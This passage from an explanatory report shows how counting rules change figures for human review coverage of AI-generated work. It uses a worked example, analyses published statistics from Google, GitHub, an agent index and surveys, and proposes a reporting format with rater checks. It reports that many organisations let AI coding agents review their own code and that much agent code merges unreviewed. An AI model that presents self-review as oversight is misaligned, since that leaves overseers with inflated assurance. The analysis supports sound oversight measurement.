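An organisation that has classified its outputs and recorded who checked them still has to decide which outputs to include in the total and which checks count as review. These decisions can change the coverage figure by tens of percentage points. Suppose a company finishes 1,000 outputs in a quarter and has complete records for all of them.

| Origin | Outputs | Independently reviewed | Share reviewed |
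|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 200 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Human-drafted, AI-revised | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| AI-drafted, human-edited | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| AI only | 400 | 200 | 50% |

An AI system contributed to 800 of the outputs, and 360 of those had an independent review. If the total includes all 800 and only independent reviews count, coverage is 360/800, or 45%.

### One set of records, seven results

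The table below applies other rules to the same work. The last column is the total minus the reviewed count.

| Rule | Reviewed | Total | Coverage | Unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI contribution, independent reviews only | 360 | 800 | 45% | 440 |
| First drafter, independent reviews only | 300 | 650 | 46% | 350 |
| Last to touch, independent reviews only | 260 | 550 | 47% | 290 |
| All mixed work treated as human, independent reviews only | 200 | 400 | 50% | 200 |
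| Any AI contribution, edits count as reviews | 510 | 800 | 64% | 290 |
| Last to touch, edits count as reviews | 510 | 550 | 93% | 40 |
| All mixed work treated as human, edits count as reviews | 450 | 400 | 112.5% | −50 |

The four rules that count only independent reviews give similar percentages, between 45% and 50%, but the number of unreviewed outputs varies much more. Treating mixed work as human removes 400 outputs from the total, including 240 that nobody had independently reviewed.

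Counting edits as reviews changes coverage more, raising it to 64%. All 250 edited drafts now count as reviewed, but only 100 of them had an independent review, so the reviewed count grows by 150.

Combining the two changes produces the largest errors. In the bottom row, the company removes edited drafts from the total by treating them as human work, but still counts the edits as reviews of AI work. The reviewed count is 250 edits plus 200 independent reviews, while the total is only the 400 outputs that AI wrote alone.

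A coverage of 112.5% is obviously wrong, so someone would catch the mistake before publishing it. The 93% in the row above comes from the same mistake but looks like an excellent result. This could easily happen, because git-blame credits each line to whoever changed it last. One team could take the AI total from git-blame while another counts edited drafts in an editing log, and a manager who divides one number by the other would get 93%.

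The percentage passes 100% only when the edited drafts outnumber the unreviewed outputs left in the total. The bottom row has 250 edited drafts and 200 unreviewed outputs. Under the last-to-touch rule there are 290 unreviewed outputs, so the result stays below 100%. An organisation that reviews little of its AI work is therefore less likely to notice the error than one that reviews a lot. A dashboard that caps percentages at 100 would hide the error.

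Suppose an AI system revised 40 of the 200 independently reviewed AI-only outputs after the reviews. Nobody has examined the final versions, so the strict figure falls to 320/800, or 40%. The rule that treats mixed work as human now also gives 40% (160/400), because people have reviewed 40% of each class.

### Forms of double counting

Double counting means using one human act, such as an edit, as evidence of both authorship and review. It can happen within a single fraction, between two published statistics, or in a count of events.

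The 93% and 112.5% figures both come from counting edited outputs inconsistently in the numerator and denominator, since each edit removes an output from the total but adds one to the reviewed count. Calculating both counts from one list with a row for each output, and counting an output as reviewed only if it is also in the total, avoids this mismatch and rules out any result above 100%.

Requiring every reviewed output to also be in the total doesn't rule out the 64%, because all 510 outputs counted as reviewed meet that condition. But for 150 of them, the only evidence of review is the edit that made them mixed work. Detecting these cases requires a record of who checked each output and whether they also wrote part of it.

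**Across two published statistics.** The company might publish two figures in the same report:

- people wrote at least part of 60% of outputs (600 of 1,000)
- people reviewed 64% of outputs that AI contributed to (510 of 800)

The authorship and review figures are each correct under their own definitions. In total, 200 outputs had neither a human author nor a reviewer. A reader would naturally take the figures as measures of two separate safeguards, and might apply the overall unreviewed rate of 36% to the 40% of outputs that AI wrote alone, which gives about 145. This estimate is too low by more than a quarter because the edits raised the review figure without adding any reviews of the work AI did alone.

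The company can prevent this with one more sentence, stating that 150 of the 510 count as reviewed only because someone edited them.

An event count can include the same output more than once, because software logs record each event, such as a saved edit or an approval, separately. If the company adds its 250 edited drafts to its 360 independent reviews, it can report 610 human checks on 800 outputs, or 76%. But this counts 100 outputs twice, because they had both an edit and an independent review.

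Omar corrected one line of Copilot's change and approved it. The log now shows a commit and an approval, though he may have read the code only once. An organisation that reports "human contributions" and "human reviews" would add one to each count.

Re-reviewing revised work is good practice, but it can also inflate an event count. If reviewers recheck the 40 outputs that AI revised after review, the log will contain 400 reviews of 360 outputs. Dividing reviews by total outputs gives 50%, although true coverage has only returned to 45%. The inflation is probably worse for AI work, since *Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises an analysis of review conversations in which people went through more rounds for AI-generated code.

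### Reading the figures that companies publish

Few organisations publish review coverage. Instead, they publish shares of AI authorship, human involvement or approval, and readers often take these figures as evidence about review.

**AI-generated and approved.** Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% on 22 April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes the AI code as subject to engineers' approval. The statement joins a fact about authorship to a fact about checking, and readers can interpret the result in two ways. Review coverage is

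(share of all work that is AI-produced and reviewed) / (share of all work that is AI-produced)

If AI generated 75% of the code and engineers approved all of it, the numerator and denominator are both 75%, so approval coverage is 100%. If the 75% includes only the AI code that engineers approved, it is just the numerator, and the denominator could be larger. With AI generating 90% of new code, for example, coverage would be 75/90, or 83%. EconoTimes' wording fits the 100% interpretation better, and so does the ordinary practice of approving code before merging it. In the worked example, the equivalent numerator is 360 of 1,000, or 36%, and calculating the 45% coverage also requires knowing that AI contributed to 800 outputs.

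An approval is also weaker evidence than a review, but The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates the code and human developers then review it. Someone who reads only that article would reasonably conclude that Google has full review coverage, which an approval can't establish.

Other surveys define AI-written code differently. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked developers how much of the code they contributed in 2025 was AI-generated or significantly AI-assisted. The 979 answers averaged 42%. In a survey of 200 US technology managers published by New Relic, a software monitoring company, 67% estimated that AI had generated or significantly refactored between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code.

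Both definitions include human drafts that AI significantly revised. In the worked example, they would count between 650 and 800 outputs as AI work. DX counts only code that AI generated without major human rewrites, which excludes heavily edited AI drafts and would give a total between 400 and 650. EconoTimes warns against averaging the Google, Sonar and New Relic figures, because they also describe different groups of people and different work.

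GitHub's figures follow the first-drafter rule. More than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an AI agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). These AI-drafted pull requests numbered 110 million, about six times the March number. In the worked example, this rule leaves out the 150 outputs that a human drafted and an AI revised, 90 of which had no independent review.

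None of these shares measures how much of the work people checked. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes AI systems' growing capacity to produce code "without human supervision", then immediately cites Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code. That figure would be the same whether Anthropic had reviewed all of the code or none of it.

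**Human involvement.** In October 2026 Google reported that about 88% of code changes at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly reports that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development "but humans remain involved". The 88% figure measures human involvement, which is not necessarily oversight.

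According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, 11.9% of merge requests (pull requests) were "fully autonomous", meaning that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions and the AI system did nearly everything else alone. The 88.1% figure is the remaining share.

So the number measures how much people took part before the work was finished, and it can move in the opposite direction from the amount of review. A developer who types "try again" three times and merges the result unread adds to the 88.1%, while one who gives a single clear instruction, reads every line and approves the result adds to the 11.9%. An output that a person only steered still counts as AI only, because steering isn't authorship.

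The 88.1% may also include work that AI barely touched. Huxiu reports that AI completed 91.3% of code changes, which leaves 8.7% to people. If both percentages describe the same set of changes, then 79.4% were AI changes with substantial human steering, and the remaining 8.7 points were human work that shouldn't count toward an AI total. But the 91.3% is for code changes and the 88.1% is for merge requests, so the subtraction may not be valid.

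In the worked example, the nearest equivalent is the share of outputs that people wrote at least partly, which is 60%. That share would still be 60% if the company stopped reviewing altogether.

Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an online index of what coding agents do on GitHub, comes closest to measuring review coverage. It reports that 45.5% of merged agent pull requests had a human reviewer. The sample is 268 pull requests merged between 16 July and 14 August 2026 in "significant" projects, meaning those that an organisation owns or at least ten users have starred. In a sample that size, chance alone could move the figure by about 6 points either way.

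The choice of projects matters a great deal for some agents.

| Agent | Human reviewer, significant projects | Human reviewer, all projects |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 79.5% | 66.7% |
| Cursor | 70.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code | 44.4% | 31.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Devin | 32.0% | 13.3% |

Small personal projects often have no second person to review the work, which probably explains much of the difference between the columns. Someone studying how companies oversee agents would want only the significant projects, while someone studying how much agent code enters public software unread would want all projects.

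Amplifying doesn't define "human reviewer" where it reports these figures. On GitHub the term could include a person who left one comment, or the person who asked the agent for the work. Counting the requester would affect agents unequally. Copilot opens pull requests from its own account, so the developer who requested the change can appear as its reviewer. A developer who runs Claude Code on her computer usually opens the pull request herself, and as its author she can't approve it. She might read both changes with equal care but appear as a reviewer only of Copilot's. This can't fully explain Copilot's high rate, since Devin also works from its own account and has a far lower rate.

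The index is therefore good evidence that a large share of visible agent work on GitHub gets no human review, because a looser definition of a reviewer could only make the 54.5% figure too low. It is much weaker evidence that the other 45.5% had an independent human review.

**Reviews by AI.** A company that reports code as "reviewed" may not mean that a person reviewed it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisation relied on AI coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 14% said their organisation consistently applied clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. CodeRabbit gains if readers think code review is in trouble, but it has no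 obvious reason to exaggerate how many companies let agents review their own code.

In the worked example, suppose an AI reviewer checks the 200 AI-only outputs that no person has reviewed. Counting its checks raises coverage from 45% to 70% (560/800) with no additional human review.

### A form for reporting coverage

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by publishing a table of outputs by origin and type of check, so that readers can calculate whichever figure they prefer. The table below shows the worked example after three changes. The 40 out-of-date reviews no longer count, the AI reviewer has examined its 200 outputs, and the company has found that 80 of the 200 outputs it had filed as human-only have no reliable record of origin.

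| Origin | Independent review | Author's own check only | Edited, no check recorded | AI check only | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| Human-drafted, AI-revised | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 150 |
| AI-drafted, human-edited | 100 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| AI only | 160 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 40 | 400 |
| Alternating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
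| **Total** | **410** | **150** | **60** | **200** | **180** | **1,000** |

Each output is in one cell, under the strongest check it received, so no act counts twice. The "AI only" row has no checks by the author because no person wrote any of those outputs. The human-only row lets readers compare how often people check each other's work with how often they check AI's, but it isn't part of review coverage.

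Beside the table, the company should state what it counts as one output, the period the figures cover, and the date on which it judged whether each review was still valid. Without that date, it could improve its figures by waiting a month and reviewing outputs already in use. The same records would fill in the human review field of GovAI's Metric #9.

The headline coverage figure is 320 of 800, or 40%. The company also shows how much this figure changes if readers accept weaker kinds of check.

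| What counts as a review | Count | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of the final version | 320 | 40% |
| Also the author's own check | 440 | 55% |
| Also any edit | 500 | 62.5% |
| Also an AI check | 700 | 87.5% |

Every class has the same review rate here, so the authorship rule does not change the percentage. It does change the number of unreviewed outputs, which is 480 under the any-contribution rule and 240 if only AI-only work counts. A company that uses cutoffs can add a line for each cutoff.

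The unknown row adds uncertainty. Coverage is 320/860, or 37%, if AI produced all 60 of the unreviewed unknown outputs and none of the 20 reviewed ones. In the opposite case it is 340/820, or 41%. The company could narrow that range with a corrected detector estimate, but the benefit would be small because there are so few unknown outputs.

The company should name its headline rule in advance and keep it from one period to the next, as it should with cutoffs, because its critics will quote 37% and its press office 87.5%.

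All the figures above depend on the company's own records, which can be wrong in the same ways as provenance tags and approvals. Two people who neither wrote nor reviewed any of the work should therefore re-examine a random sample. For each output, they look at the saved drafts, version dates and approvals without seeing how the company classified it in its table. Each decides separately who contributed content and whether anyone independently reviewed the final version.

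Say they examine 100 of the 800 AI-touched outputs and reach these conclusions about review.

| | Rater B: reviewed | Rater B: not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: reviewed | 34 | 8 |
| Rater A: not reviewed | 6 | 52 |

They agree on 86 outputs. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and a standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

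Rater A marked 42% of the outputs as reviewed and rater B marked 40%. If they had chosen at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.42 × 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.60, or 51.6% of the outputs. They actually agreed on 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516), or 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most where review is rare. If two raters each marked 5 of 100 outputs as reviewed, with no overlap, they would still agree on 90% of the outputs. Kappa would be slightly below zero, which correctly reflects that they have no shared idea of what counts as a review.

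The company should publish how often the raters agreed before discussing their differences, since afterwards they will usually agree on everything. It should also publish the lowest and highest coverage figures the ratings support. In a sample of 100 outputs, both raters found a review in 34 and at least one found a review in 48, so the 40% in the company's records is plausible, but the definition leaves room for about 14 points of disagreement. If most of the 14 disputed outputs are of one kind, such as reports approved by the person who requested them, the company can write a rule for that case before the next count. The sampling error is also nearly 10 points either way, and halving it would take a sample of about 400.

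The raters should also check a sample of the human-only row, which would contain any AI work the tags missed. If they find AI contributions in 3 of 30 outputs, the best estimate for the whole row is 12 of 120, but with so small a sample the true number could be from about 3 to 32. Even if it were 32 and nobody had reviewed any of them, coverage would fall only from 40% to 38.5% (320/832).
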